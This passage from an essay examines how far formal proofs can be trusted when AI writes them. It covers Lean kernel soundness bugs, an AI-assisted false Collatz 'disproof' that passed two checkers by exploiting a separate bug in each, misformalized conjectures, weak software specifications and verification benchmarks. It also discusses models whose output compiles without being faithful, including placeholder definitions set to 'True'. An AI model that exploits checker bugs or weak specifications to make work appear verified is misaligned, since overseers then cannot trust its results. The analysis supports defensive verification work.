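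Finally, the challenge itself has to be right. In a discussion of Comparator's launch in the Zulip Chat Archive, one participant says that generating these files automatically from an untrusted source, such as an AI, is an "easy trap for correctness". If one model misstates Goldbach's conjecture in the challenge and another proves the misstatement, every later step still works, but the mathematician learns nothing about the conjecture. Someone still has to read that short file and the definitions it uses.

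### The kernel bugs of July 2026

A *soundness bug* is a fault that lets a proof checker accept a proof of a false statement. On 22 July 2026 the Lean developers fixed one that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. The release notes, *Lean 4.32.1* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), state that the bug didn't affect Comparator.

Three days later Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture concerns a procedure that halves a number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. Starting from 3, this gives 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1, and mathematicians have failed to settle it for nearly a century. Kumar's disproof contained no `sorry`, but it was invalid and passed only because of another bug in the kernel.

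This bug did affect Comparator. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), it could make the kernel accept any theorem. Kiran Gopinathan reported it on 28 July, and the developers, quoted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, say they pushed a fix one hour later. They describe the bug as a mistake in the program, not in the underlying theory.

The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026), from 10 August, lists several other soundness fixes, including one for a bug that affected Comparator when people used it without an external checker. Eleven days later, the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026) urged everyone to upgrade again for further fixes to the kernel and runtime.

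*Why is it all in the kernel?*, a Machine Logic blog post about the Collatz episode, points out that people have found such bugs in Isabelle and many other proof assistants besides Lean. Kumar's proof didn't fool people for long. Max and Thomas write that anyone who reviewed it, including Claude, could find the cheat. But it drew scrutiny because the conjecture is famous, and a false lemma deep inside a long proof might not get any.

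### More than one checker

The usual safeguard against these bugs is to run several checkers. Lean's kernel is small enough for other programmers to write their own versions, and Hindustan Times argues that a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another. If two checkers each wrongly accepted one bad proof in a thousand, and their faults were unrelated, only one bad proof in a million would pass both.

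Kumar's disproof passed both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda. The two programs had unrelated bugs, and the proof exploited both. The one-in-a-million calculation assumes that bad proofs hit bugs by chance, but someone who knows of a bug in each checker can write a single proof that passes both. The nanoda bug was already public, with a fix available. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen the nanoda bug report.

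The developers concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, because the false proof needed two separate bugs, but that users need current versions of both programs. That seems right, since the second checker made the false proof harder to produce and an up-to-date nanoda would have rejected it.

By late November 2026, the Lean Kernel Arena, a public site for testing Lean proof checkers, had 36 entries. The site runs them on 97 invalid proofs. Lean's official kernel rejected all 97, while nine entries accepted at least one. The tests cover only faults that somebody has already thought of, so a perfect score is limited evidence that a checker has no other bugs.

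The entries are also less independent than their number suggests. Some are variants of the same program. Another, lean4lean, derives directly from the official kernel and probably shares some of its bugs, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. It did share the Collatz bug. Two checkers with separate designs and authors therefore protect better than a larger number derived from the same code.

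Max and Thomas have bet $256 on whether these defences will hold. Max wins if, within a year of their post, an AI-generated proof of a significant result passes Comparator and experienced Lean users who examine it take at least 48 hours to find that it is flawed. Both expect more soundness bugs, but Thomas bets against Max because everything an attacker sends has to pass through Comparator's exported data, which experts can examine safely and in many different ways. He thinks tricks tend to be brittle and will fail some of those examinations. He worries most about a small trick hidden in a huge proof, since a model can easily write 100 million lines.

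Thomas makes a good case about the checker. But Max also wins if the proof is valid and the theorem is subtly misstated, and Thomas admits that he gives that possibility little analysis.

### Repairs that last and judgments that don't

The developers' fix for the Collatz bug reached everyone who upgraded, and people could recheck their old proofs without rereading them. The official kernel checks all of Mathlib in about 34 minutes of processor time, according to the Lean Kernel Arena's measurements. Each bug can also become a permanent test for every other checker.

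Correcting one formal statement does little to make the next one reliable. If someone notices that the formal version of a conjecture leaves out a case, fixing it doesn't show whether the next conjecture has been formalized faithfully. Shared definitions help somewhat, because a correction to Mathlib's definition of "prime" reaches every theorem that uses it. But a new problem needs a new statement, and a new program often needs new definitions too.

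Max and Thomas want people to treat definitions with the same suspicion as new axioms. Comparator can check axioms automatically because the list of permitted axioms has three entries and hardly ever changes. But nobody can list all permitted definitions in advance, because new work keeps requiring new ones.

Adding more checkers doesn't help with this either. De Moura told Superinteressante that members of the Lean community had run OpenAI's disputed Navier–Stokes proof, which is hundreds of thousands of lines long, through checkers they had built themselves. The proof passed, but that couldn't settle a dispute about what the theorem means.

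## How formal statements of mathematics miss their meaning

People and models often make mistakes when they translate mathematics into Lean, even though mathematics ought to be the easiest subject to write specifications for. Mathematicians define their terms before using them, and Mathlib already contains many of those definitions in Lean.

The fullest record of mistakes in formal statements comes from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's collection of 7,559 such statements, including 1,642 open research problems. The project's paper, *Formal Conjectures* (2026), classifies 291 misformalizations that contributors have found and corrected.

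### Where 291 errors came from

The paper classifies faulty formal statements by starting from the original English. If the English is accurate and explicit, the fault lies in the *translation*. If the English is accurate but leaves out detail, the statement is *underspecified*. If the English doesn't express what its author meant, the fault lies in the *source*. The paper divides these three levels into six types.

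| Level | Type | What goes wrong | Corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from what the writer expected | 9 (3%) |
| Translation | Semantic | The writer overlooks how Lean defines a kind of number or an operation | 103 (35%) |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The writer changes the claim, for example by dropping a hypothesis or misplacing "for every" | 140 (48%) |
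| Underspecified | Implicit convention | The source omits a condition that experts take for granted | 23 (8%) |
| Source | Reporting | The claim changed as people copied it from one text to another | 15 (5%) |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a real mistake, or plainly asks something its author didn't intend | 1 (0.3%) |

Misrepresentation and semantic errors make up more than four in five of the recorded cases, so in most of them the mathematics was clear and somebody mistranslated it.

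The table may understate the problems in the sources, though. A Lean expert can catch a translation error by comparing the formula with the sentence it translates. Noticing an unstated convention takes knowledge of the field, and noticing an error in the source can take knowledge of what Erdős meant in 1968. These last two kinds of error probably go unnoticed longer.

The table also gives no error rate, since nobody knows how many mistakes remain. But an audit of 100 randomly chosen statements from the collection's first fixed release found at least 14 unfaithful ones, even though the project requires human review of every contribution. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were at least as hard as intended, four had no proof as written, and three were weaker than intended. The sample contained no open problems, and half of the statements were simpler supporting ones. The rate for open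 problems could well be higher, because nobody has yet tested those statements by proving them.

### Corrections of a few symbols

A polynomial such as 3x² + x + 5 has only odd coefficients. A contributor to Formal Conjectures defined this property in Lean as follows, put into words:

`for every natural number i, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd`

It looks like a direct translation. But Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and above the polynomial's degree those coefficients are all 0. The example has 0 as its coefficient of x³, and 0 is even, so it fails the test. So does every other polynomial. Any conjecture that began "every polynomial with odd coefficients" was therefore vacuously true, and any conjecture that such a polynomial exists was false. The correction adds a limit:

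`for every i up to the degree of f, the coefficient of xⁱ in f is odd`

This was a semantic error. The contributor understood the mathematics and the sentence, but overlooked how Lean represents polynomials.

Erdős Problem 944 suffered from misrepresentation. It asks whether graphs of a certain kind exist for every k from 4 upwards and every r from 1 upwards. A graph here is a set of points with lines joining some of them, and one of the conditions is that colouring the points so that joined points differ takes k colours. The Lean version amounted to this:

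`given a set V of points: for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, some graph on V has the property`

The set V might have only three points, and no graph on three points needs four colours. The answer to the formal question was therefore no, whatever the answer to Erdős's question. Lean lets authors declare a symbol once and use it in many theorems, and this theorem had picked up such a V. The correction moves V inside the sentence, so that it can depend on k and r:

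`for every k ≥ 4 and r ≥ 1, there is a set V and a graph on V with the property`

A misplaced bracket can also change what a formal statement means. Part of Erdős Problem 1054 is to determine whether the upper limit of f(n)/n is infinite, meaning that f(n)/n exceeds any given bound for infinitely many n. In the Lean version, the bracket made the upper limit apply to the whole equation "f(n)/n = ∞". That would be nonsense to a mathematician, but it compiles because Lean orders truth values, with false below true, so a sequence of equations has an upper limit too. The formal question became whether f(n)/n equals infinity for infinitely many n, which it never does because f(n) is always a whole number.

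These errors changed the answer or made the question trivial, but an unwanted hypothesis can also leave a theorem true and interesting but narrower than people think. Boris Alexeev proved Erdős Problem 124 with Aristotle, an automated prover. The formal statement came from Formal Conjectures and contained an unintended condition. A proof that used the condition would have covered only the cases where it holds. Aristotle's proof happened not to use it, so the result holds without it.

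### When the English is at fault

Ben Green's list of open problems includes a question about two sets of whole numbers between 1 and N, each with at least N<sup>0.49</sup> members. Must there be a member of one set and a member of the other whose sum is composite? The first Lean version covered every N from 1 upwards. When N is 1, both sets contain only the number 1. The only possible sum is then 2, which is prime, so the answer to this version was no. Green was asking about large N, as readers in his field would have assumed.

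The only mathematical error in the table is Erdős Problem 728. It asks for whole numbers a, b and n such that a!·b! divides n!·(a+b−n)!, with a and b each larger than a small fixed fraction of n. (Here n! means the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n.) It also requires a + b to exceed n by more than a given multiple of log n. As worded, the problem is easily solved by letting a and b both equal n. The two products are then identical, and a + b exceeds n by n, which soon outgrows any multiple of log n. The corrected problem rules out this answer by also requiring a + b to stay within a larger multiple of log n above n.

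Several attempts to formalize Erdős Problem 978 in Lean improved its informal statement by adding three conditions. The problem takes a polynomial f of degree k and originally asked whether f(n) is (k−2)-power-free for infinitely many n. A number is m-power-free if no prime raised to the power m divides it. The first added condition is that k is greater than 3. If k were 3, f(n) would have to be 1-power-free, which means having no prime factors, and f(n) can equal 1 or −1 only finitely often. The second is that no prime has a (k−2)th power that divides every value of f, since then no value would qualify. The third is that k isn't a power of two. Anyone who knows the area would probably set aside the trivial cases without noticing, but a formal statement has to exclude them.

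These repairs were possible because people could tell what the author wanted. Sometimes they can't, as with Erdős Problem 741, whose answer depends on the meaning of "density". The density of a set of whole numbers is the share of the numbers from 1 to N that belong to it, as N grows. For the even numbers, the share settles at one half, but for the numbers whose first digit is 1, it keeps swinging between about 1/9, as when N is 999, and about 5/9, as when N is 1,999. Mathematicians call the high value the upper density and the low value the lower density, and say that the set has no exact density.

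Problem 741 didn't specify a type of density. Adamczewski and Bloom report that AlphaProof Nexus disproved part (i) for exact density and proved it for upper density, and that the version for lower density is still open. When Bloom selected problems for the FrontierMath test, several contained more than one candidate question, and he chose the one that best captured the "spirit" of the problem, usually the hardest. This is sensible for a test of ability, because a model can otherwise succeed by resolving a version nobody intended, as Google DeepMind's Aletheia did with some Erdős problems.

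### The Navier–Stokes problem as written

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves under pressure, viscosity and any outside force, such as the push of a propeller. The famous question is whether motion that starts smoothly can develop a singularity, where the speed grows without limit in a finite time. Charles Fefferman wrote the official description of the problem for the Clay Mathematics Institute, and a proof of any one of its four statements, A to D, counts as a solution. Under A and B, smooth motion always stays smooth when no outside force acts. Under C and D, smooth motion can break down, and a smooth outside force is allowed.

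OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, announced a proof of statements C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a shrinking vortex spins faster until its speed becomes infinite, while the fluid's total energy stays finite. About 10,000 agents running on an internal model found the proof, and GPT-6 Astra then took 17 hours to formalize and check it in Lean.

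*Formal Conjectures* explains that OpenAI took the theorem statement from the paper's collection, rather than writing one to suit its proof, and changed only technical details such as imports and notation.

Even so, the theorem leaves open whether a fluid with no force on it can ever break down, which many people thought was the prize question. Statement A concerns fluids with no force on them, and statement C concerns fluids that may have one, so a proof of C doesn't rule out A.

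According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, the gap went unnoticed because most experts leave the force out when they write the equations, having assumed that a breakdown would happen with or without it. *Navier–Stokes Existence or Breakdown* (2026), notes from a lecture that Javier Gómez-Serrano gave in June, also omits the force from its summary of the problem: given smooth initial data, do smooth solutions exist for all time, or can singularities form? Two mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had meanwhile realised that the force might offer a way to solve the problem.

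Scientific American concludes that the proof solves the Clay problem "as written" but not the version many experts have in mind. The method depends so heavily on the force that it's unclear whether anyone can extend the proof to the case without it. Some mathematicians may therefore call the result a loophole.

That seems too harsh. OpenAI's result would be easy to get if the force were infinite, because the breakdown would then be built into the force. A smooth force rules this out. The hard part was making the quantities that become infinite cancel precisely, so that what remains is smooth. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had shown by 2023 that a version of the simpler Euler equations can break down, but with a messier force than the prize allows.

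Fefferman's reaction also counts against the charge. He told Quanta Magazine that he "was thrilled that the problem was solved", and since he wrote the official text, his opinion is the best available evidence of its purpose. But in the same article he gives a reason for caring about fluids without walls: "without a boundary it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff". By that reasoning, a breakdown without an outside force would be even more interesting, because only the fluid could be responsible.

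Both camps can agree on everything Lean checked and still disagree about what the problem was intended to ask. If the intent was to ask exactly what Fefferman wrote, the statement OpenAI proved is faithful. If the intent was to learn about fluids with no external force, the error is in the source, an official document that mathematicians had been reading since 2000. As long as nobody could prove any of the four statements, it made little difference that people had different questions in mind.

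The Clay Institute doesn't have to decide soon. Even if a journal had published the proof at once, the institute's two-year wait would rule out a prize before September 2028, and OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim one. TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem* reported that mathematicians had not yet independently accepted the claim. The Lean proof has passed every check that people have run on it so far, but whether an unforced fluid can break down is still an open problem.

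### Translations that compile

Famous problems get close scrutiny, which most formal statements never receive. miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and Lean, is a better guide to ordinary practice. Developers have long used it to test provers and translators separately. In results published by 2025, the best translator reportedly got 97% of the problems right, and the best prover solved 69%. If both figures held up, a system that translated each problem and then proved it should have solved about two thirds of them.

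In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) built a system to prove formal versions of math problems and gave it credit only when the theorem it proved matched the original problem. It scored about 36%.

Part of the gap came from how the translations were graded. The 97% figure came from a language model's grading, and when people who knew Lean checked the same translator's output, they accepted only about 66%. The benchmark was also flawed, because in more than half the problems the Lean didn't match the English, and the Lean was often easier. Some statements covered only non-negative numbers when the problem allowed any real number, and others gave away the answer. The provers had earned some of their 69% on these easier versions. Sixteen of the problems had no solution as stated.

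Ospanov and colleagues corrected over 300 of the Lean statements and also fixed the English. The translator and prover that did best on the original test problems scored 49% there. They scored 62% on a corrected version that keeps the competitions' wording, and 70% on an easier corrected version in which the English also gives the answer. The models were the same, so the difference came from the statements.

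*Formal Conjectures* notes that provers now routinely solve over 99% of miniF2F, so proving is no longer the obstacle on this benchmark. Progress in translation is harder to measure because someone has to judge each result.

In *LEAN-GAP*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) set out to formalize all 1,966 exercises in *Abstract Algebra* by Dummit and Foote, a standard graduate text, and have finished 430. Once the software was in place, scanning the book and producing the Lean code took little human work. Checking that each Lean statement matched its exercise took the most time, even though the material was standard and the team consisted of mathematicians with PhDs and advanced graduate students. At least two team members check each exercise.

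Results from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on GPT-5, show why people still need to check that a formal statement that compiles matches the original exercise. Codex resubmitted each failed attempt with Lean's error message and eventually produced files that compiled for 95.5% of the exercises. Claude Opus 4.7, acting as judge, rated 51.2% of the files faithful and another 38.4% partly faithful.

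The 51.2% figure is rough because Lee and colleagues didn't calibrate the model judge against experts, and model judges err in both directions. In one miniF2F comparison that gave each translator a single attempt, the model judge accepted 59% of one translator's output, while people accepted 88%. GPT-5 is also more than a year old, and newer models probably translate better. But the gap between 95.5% and 51.2% is too wide for the judge's errors alone to explain. Compiler error messages can't close it, because a statement that compiles produces none, even if it is unfaithful.

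People made mistakes in this project as well. One exercise was to find the inverse of a product in a group, where the order of multiplication matters. The inverses must appear in reverse order, just as you take off your shoes before your socks. The human-written Lean statement kept the inverses in the original order, and Claude caught the error.

Part of another exercise is to prove that, for an odd prime p and a positive whole number n, (1 + p) raised to the power p<sup>n−2</sup> does not leave remainder 1 on division by pⁿ. This makes no sense when n is 1, because the exponent p<sup>−1</sup> isn't a whole number. The textbook should have required n to be at least 2, a correction any reader of the book would have made silently. But Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, and 1 − 2 is defined as 0, so the exponent becomes p<sup>0</sup>, which is 1. For p = 3, the formal statement is then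 that 4 does not leave remainder 1 on division by 3. That is false, and Aristotle found it as a counterexample.

### Trouble in the definitions underneath

Every formal statement rests on definitions, and those rest on others. Min, He and colleagues (2026), in *Theory-Level Autoformalization*, describe this as a tower and illustrate it with Euclidean geometry. Points and basic relations, such as two points lying on the same side of a line, are at the bottom. Angles and triangles are defined in terms of these, and notation and helpful lemmas come next. Pythagoras's theorem is at the top, and someone who reads only the theorem is trusting everything below it.

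The error in the formal statement of Erdős Problem 274 came from a definition it relied on. The problem asks whether a group can be divided into pieces of different sizes, each a shifted copy of a subgroup. A contributor used Mathlib's definition `Partition`, but when applied to subgroups, it requires only that the pieces *generate* the whole group, while the problem needs the pieces together to *contain* all of it. For example, the multiples of 2 and the multiples of 3 together generate every whole number, since 3 − 2 = 1 and you can get any whole number from 1, but neither set contains 1. A reader who relied on the name `Partition` would have approved the statement.

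If each definition independently had a 1% chance of being unfaithful, a statement that rests on fifty definitions would have only about a 61% chance that all of them are faithful. Real definitions aren't all equally risky. The older parts of Mathlib have had years of use, so most of the risk lies in recent definitions written for a particular purpose. Formal Conjectures has 251 files of definitions and lemmas that its statements need and Mathlib lacks.

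Models can get new definitions wrong. Lee and colleagues searched GPT-5's output for suspicious patterns and found 14 definitions consisting only of the word `True`. If "solvable group" is defined this way, every group is solvable. A wrong definition of "prime" could similarly make Goldbach's conjecture trivial.

Published error rates fit this picture only loosely. Min and colleagues cite mistakes in 118 of the 371 human-written statements (31.8%) in ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics. For PutnamBench, which comes from a university competition, they cite at least 58 in 672 (8.6%). Undergraduate courses use more abstract objects than most competition problems, which may explain some of the difference. One team may also have been more careful than the other.

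Statements about whole numbers should be the least likely to be misformalized, which is partly why Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*, chose 492 conjectures about integer sequences. They mostly involve integers and elementary operations and don't depend on a long chain of definitions. When Tsoukalas and colleagues ran AlphaProof Nexus on the same conjectures, people reviewed all 44 that it resolved and found no misformalizations.

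Adamczewski still expects some of the 492 to be wrong, and the wrong ones to be easier to resolve. If, for example, 50 of 1,000 open problems were misformalized, and a model could settle 60% of those but only 3% of the rest, it would settle 30 misformalized problems and about 28 correct ones. More than half of its apparent discoveries would then fail to address the intended problems. The review of the 44 suggests that the problem is far less severe for integer sequences. But a low error rate across a whole collection doesn't guarantee a low rate among the problems a machine has solved. Formal Conjectures has people inspect every claimed solution to an open problem.

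Min and colleagues point out that in subjects Mathlib covers poorly, such as numerical analysis, most of the work is constructing the definitions. The best method they cite translates 71.4% of the geometry statements correctly once people have supplied all the underlying layers of definitions. They knew of no method that attempted to write those layers. AxiomMath's agents had to write such layers for the Stacks Project, so that library would be a good place to measure how often machine-written definitions are faithful.

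## How software specifications fall short

Most programs, unlike Goldbach's conjecture, don't start from terms people agreed on long ago. Someone who wants to specify a payroll system has to find out what should happen when an employee changes jobs in the middle of a pay period. Often nobody has decided, so whoever writes the program makes the decision, perhaps without noticing.

Published standards leave decisions open too. DEFLATE is the compression format used in ZIP files and PNG images, and zlib is its best-known implementation. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* credits zlib with a clean written specification. But in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*, Nayuki describes writing a decompressor from the standards document alone and finding cases it doesn't settle.

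A theorem about a program also relies on assumptions that a theorem about prime numbers doesn't need. The program's theorem is about a mathematical model of it, and applies to the real program only if the compiler, the processor and the rest of the environment behave as the model assumes.

### Two meanings of "remove duplicates"

Lahiri gives the example of a user who asks a language model to remove duplicates from a list of whole numbers. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4. It could also drop every number that occurs more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A typical model writes the first program, so a user who wanted the second gets code that looks right but returns the wrong list.

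Each reading has its own postcondition:

`keep one copy: x is in the result exactly when x is in the input`

`drop repeated numbers: x is in the result exactly when x occurs once in the input`

Both also need a condition that no number occurs twice in the result. Each program has a valid proof against its own postcondition, so checking the proofs with a proof assistant can't show the user which program to choose. If a model writes both the program and the postcondition, it will probably interpret the request the same way both times, and the proof will succeed.

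Writing the postcondition is harder than it looks, even for a function this small. Lahiri's Python version of the second reading checks that every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and that every number occurring exactly once in the input is in the result. This resolves the ambiguity, but it would still accept a function that adds duplicates. For example, the result 1, 1, 3, 4 passes both checks, because 1 occurs only once in the input.

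### A contract that the empty list satisfies

Lahiri's other example is a function that returns the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 wrote a contract for it in Dafny, a programming language with built-in verification. The contract has two conditions:

`for every x: if x is in the result, then x is in both lists`

`no x occurs twice in the result`

Expert reviewers labelled this contract "strong", but it doesn't require the function to find any common elements. If the lists are 1, 2, 3 and 2, 3, 4, the right answer is 2, 3, yet the contract also accepts 2 alone, 3 alone and the empty list. Replacing "if" with "if and only if" fixes this, because everything in both lists then has to appear in the result.

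The reviewers' mistake is understandable because, in English, "the common elements are the ones in both lists" covers both directions, and a reader who knows what the function is for may supply the half missing from the contract without noticing. An automated test exposed the gap. In the same evaluation, such tests found three specifications that people had mislabelled and two that copy-and-paste errors had made inconsistent.

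### What lean-zip's theorems cover

The main theorem of lean-zip, the zlib conversion that Claude produced for Kim Morrison, is that decompressing compressed data returns the original. A pair of functions that left the data unchanged would also satisfy this theorem, so as a specification of compression it has the same kind of gap as the "common elements" contract. Even a program that followed the DEFLATE format exactly could satisfy the theorem without compressing anything, because DEFLATE allows data to be stored uncompressed.

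Requiring the output to be smaller than the input would not repair the specification, because no program could meet that requirement. There are 2ⁿ different files of n bits and only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones, counting the empty file. If every n-bit file became shorter, at least two would compress to the same file, and the decompressor couldn't recover both. Users want ordinary files to get smaller, but nobody has a formal definition of an ordinary file.

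A round-trip theorem also can't show that other software can open the compressed data. If the compressor and decompressor misread the format in the same way, their errors would cancel out and the theorem would still hold.

*When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* reports separate lean-zip round-trip proofs for raw DEFLATE and for gzip, a related file format, but these have the same gap. It also describes an optimized version that Claude was still proving equivalent to the first. Other proofs concern Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes, and the checksum that detects damaged data. The published accounts mention no theorem about the size of the output.

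The evidence that lean-zip works with other software is that it passed zlib's existing test suite. The essay describes this as "confirming behavioral equivalence", which is too strong for a finite set of tests, but a program that compressed nothing or misread the format would probably have failed some of them.

A stricter approach is to formalize the DEFLATE standard itself and prove the decompressor correct against it. Senjak (2018) did much of this work in Rocq and also proved that a compression algorithm is the inverse of decompression, which he believed no one had done before. He describes his main contribution as a "well-tested" formalization of the standard. He could prove programs correct against this formalization, but he could check the formalization itself only against an English document.

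### An attack on lean-zip

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, describes a weekend experiment in 2026. The blogger removed the theorems, specifications and documentation from a copy of lean-zip so that Claude wouldn't see that the code had been proved correct and give up early. He then had Claude look for security flaws, mainly by fuzzing, or running a program on huge numbers of odd or malformed inputs and watching for failures.

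Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including compression, decompression and archive unpacking. It also wrote 48 files by hand, modelled on attacks that had worked against zlib. After 105,823,818 runs, it had found no memory errors in the verified code but two faults elsewhere.

One bug was in the parser that reads ZIP archives, for which lean-zip had no theorems. The parser tried to reserve as much memory as the data size listed in the archive, without checking that number against the size of the file. A tiny archive that listed an enormous data size would therefore crash the program.

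The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for jobs such as reserving memory. If a program asked for an extremely large block, the size calculation overflowed and the runtime reserved a very small one. The program could then write data past the end of the block, which is a classic security flaw. When the post appeared, the fault affected every released version of Lean 4 and a fix was pending.

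The theorems deserve only part of the credit for the verified code's clean result, which the blog calls remarkable. Lean prevents most memory errors in any program written in it, even one without proofs. Claude, which did not know about the theorems, credited Lean's type system in its own assessment. The round-trip theorem states that data comes back intact, which tools that look for crashes and memory errors hardly test.

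Proving more of the usual properties might not have caught the parser's fault either. In Lean's logic, a sequence of bytes can have any length and memory never runs out. A theorem that the parser returns the right contents could therefore have been true of a parser that runs out of memory and crashes. To catch the fault, somebody would have had to think of limiting memory use and then find a way to state that limit in Lean.

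### Unproved code around a proved core

Researchers had found faults just outside the proofs before. CompCert is a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the code it produces behaves like the source program. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues published tests of C compilers using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They had reported more than 325 bugs in various compilers. In CompCert they found errors in the front end, which had no proof at the time, but none in the verified optimizations after about six years of processor time.

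They also found that CompCert could generate an instruction containing a number too large for the 16 bits available. CompCert's formal model of the processor had no limit on the size of that number, so the proof didn't exclude such instructions. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected them.

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues examined three verified distributed systems, in which several computers must stay in agreement even when some of them fail. They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the code connecting the verified part to the network and the operating system, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found none in the verified protocols, but some of the 16 could crash servers or return wrong results to clients.

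In these studies, the proofs worked where people had applied them, so the remaining bugs were at the boundary between the verified code and its surroundings. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* argues that this boundary will matter less as more components carry proofs, because components proved against a shared specification are certain to work together. That is right if the specification covers everything that one component needs from another. The failures in Fonseca's study came mostly from false assumptions in the verified code about its surroundings.

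In *The Specification Spectrum*, an essay from Imperial College London, Livshits doubts that the boundary between verified code and the software around it will go away. A verified core still has to exchange data with databases, caches and parsers, which are often open-source libraries written in several languages.

Recent work with AI agents depends on its surroundings in the same way. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (2026) proved 22 theorems about parts of a widely used C decompression library. Unlike lean-zip, this project verified existing C code instead of rewriting it. The agents needed 1,595 sessions, and people kept control of the models and specifications. The work also exposed a case with empty input in which the C standard doesn't define the program's behavior.

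But each theorem assumes, besides the usual preconditions, that other functions, described by "imported contracts", behave as those contracts require. If one of those functions doesn't, the theorem is still true, but the program can fail.

### When the machine differs from the model

Binary search finds an item in an ordered list by looking at the middle and discarding the half that can't contain the item. To find the middle, programmers used to add the positions of the two ends and divide by 2. Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues note in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that this calculation had a bug that went unnoticed in Java's standard library for nearly a decade.

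The usual whole-number type in Java stops at 2,147,483,647. A method that finds the midpoint of a range in a list by adding the positions of the two ends and halving the sum can exceed this limit. If the ends are at positions 1.2 billion and 1.8 billion, their sum wraps round to −1,294,967,296, and half of that is negative, so it is not a valid position. Amrollahi and colleagues count this among the bugs that a specification would catch, but a specification would do so only if the proof used Java's numbers. Lean's natural numbers have no upper limit, so someone who modelled the positions with them could prove the faulty method correct.

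Decimals cause similar trouble. Differential privacy is a way to publish statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member, usually by adding random noise. The mathematics is often stated for real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, whose limited precision leaves gaps between them. Lean cites an attack by Ilya Mironov that used this difference to break the privacy guarantee.

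SampCert, a verified library Amazon uses for differential privacy, avoids the problem by drawing its noise from whole numbers, so the mathematics matches what the program does. SampCert proves its sampling methods correct in over 12,000 lines of Lean. But a custom tool translates the Lean code into the code Amazon runs, and an error in that tool could undo the guarantee.

Programs can also leak information in ways that a model of inputs and outputs leaves out. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* imagines an AI rewriting a library for encrypted connections. The new code gives the right answers, but its running time varies slightly with the secret key, so an attacker who measures it could work out the key. A proof could rule this out only if its model included timing. Even a model that includes the hardware can be incomplete. In the Rowhammer attack, repeatedly reading some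 memory cells changes the contents of neighbouring ones, an effect that almost no model of a computer's memory allows for.

No specification can describe the whole physical machine, so engineers have to choose which of its properties to include. They had to add one after the discovery of Rowhammer, in which repeatedly accessing one row of memory can flip bits in nearby rows.

### How well models write specifications

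Models can write useful specifications. Lahiri reports that model-written postconditions caught one in eight of the bugs in Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real faults from large Java projects. An incomplete postcondition can still catch a bug, but it has to cover everything that matters to provide a guarantee.

*VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can write such specifications themselves. Each model is given a Python program with a short description and some tests. It must rewrite the program in Lean, decide which theorems would show that it is correct, and prove them. The full benchmark has 884 tasks, and the main results cover 176 reference files.

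The scoring measures whether the model's file compiles, what share of its theorems the model proved, and how closely the theorems match those in a reference file that people had reviewed. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the match, giving 1 for a perfect match.

| System | Files that compile | Own theorems proved | Match with reference theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 1.000 | 0.237 | 0.102 |
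| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 1.000 | 0.114 | 0.098 |
| Sonnet 4.6, single attempt | 0.310 | 0.282 | 0.105 |
| Gemini 3 Flash preview | 0.206 | 0.043 | 0.156 |
| Leanstral v2 | 0.292 | 0.065 | 0.058 |

The overall score is the cube root of the product of the three parts, so success on one part can't make up for failure on another. Codex scores 0.29, whereas an ordinary average would give it 0.45. Gemini ran on a somewhat different set of tasks, so its row isn't directly comparable with the others.

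The two Sonnet rows are the most informative because they use the same model. In one, Sonnet worked for up to an hour with Lean's error messages, and in the other it had a single attempt with no feedback. Feedback raised the share of files that compiled from 31% to 100%, but the theorems matched the reference no better. The single attempt included a worked example, which may have helped. Still, the result is unsurprising, since Lean's error messages don't show when a model has left out an important theorem.

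Stanford Trustworthy AI Research's *VeriBench* includes a group of tasks that pair safe programs with unsafe ones. In one pair, both functions copy data into a fixed space, but only the safe version refuses to copy data that won't fit. A model might prove theorems about what the function returns in ordinary cases, but those wouldn't distinguish the two versions. The important theorem is that the function copies data only if it fits. That theorem is also too weak on its own, because a function that always refuses to copy would satisfy it.

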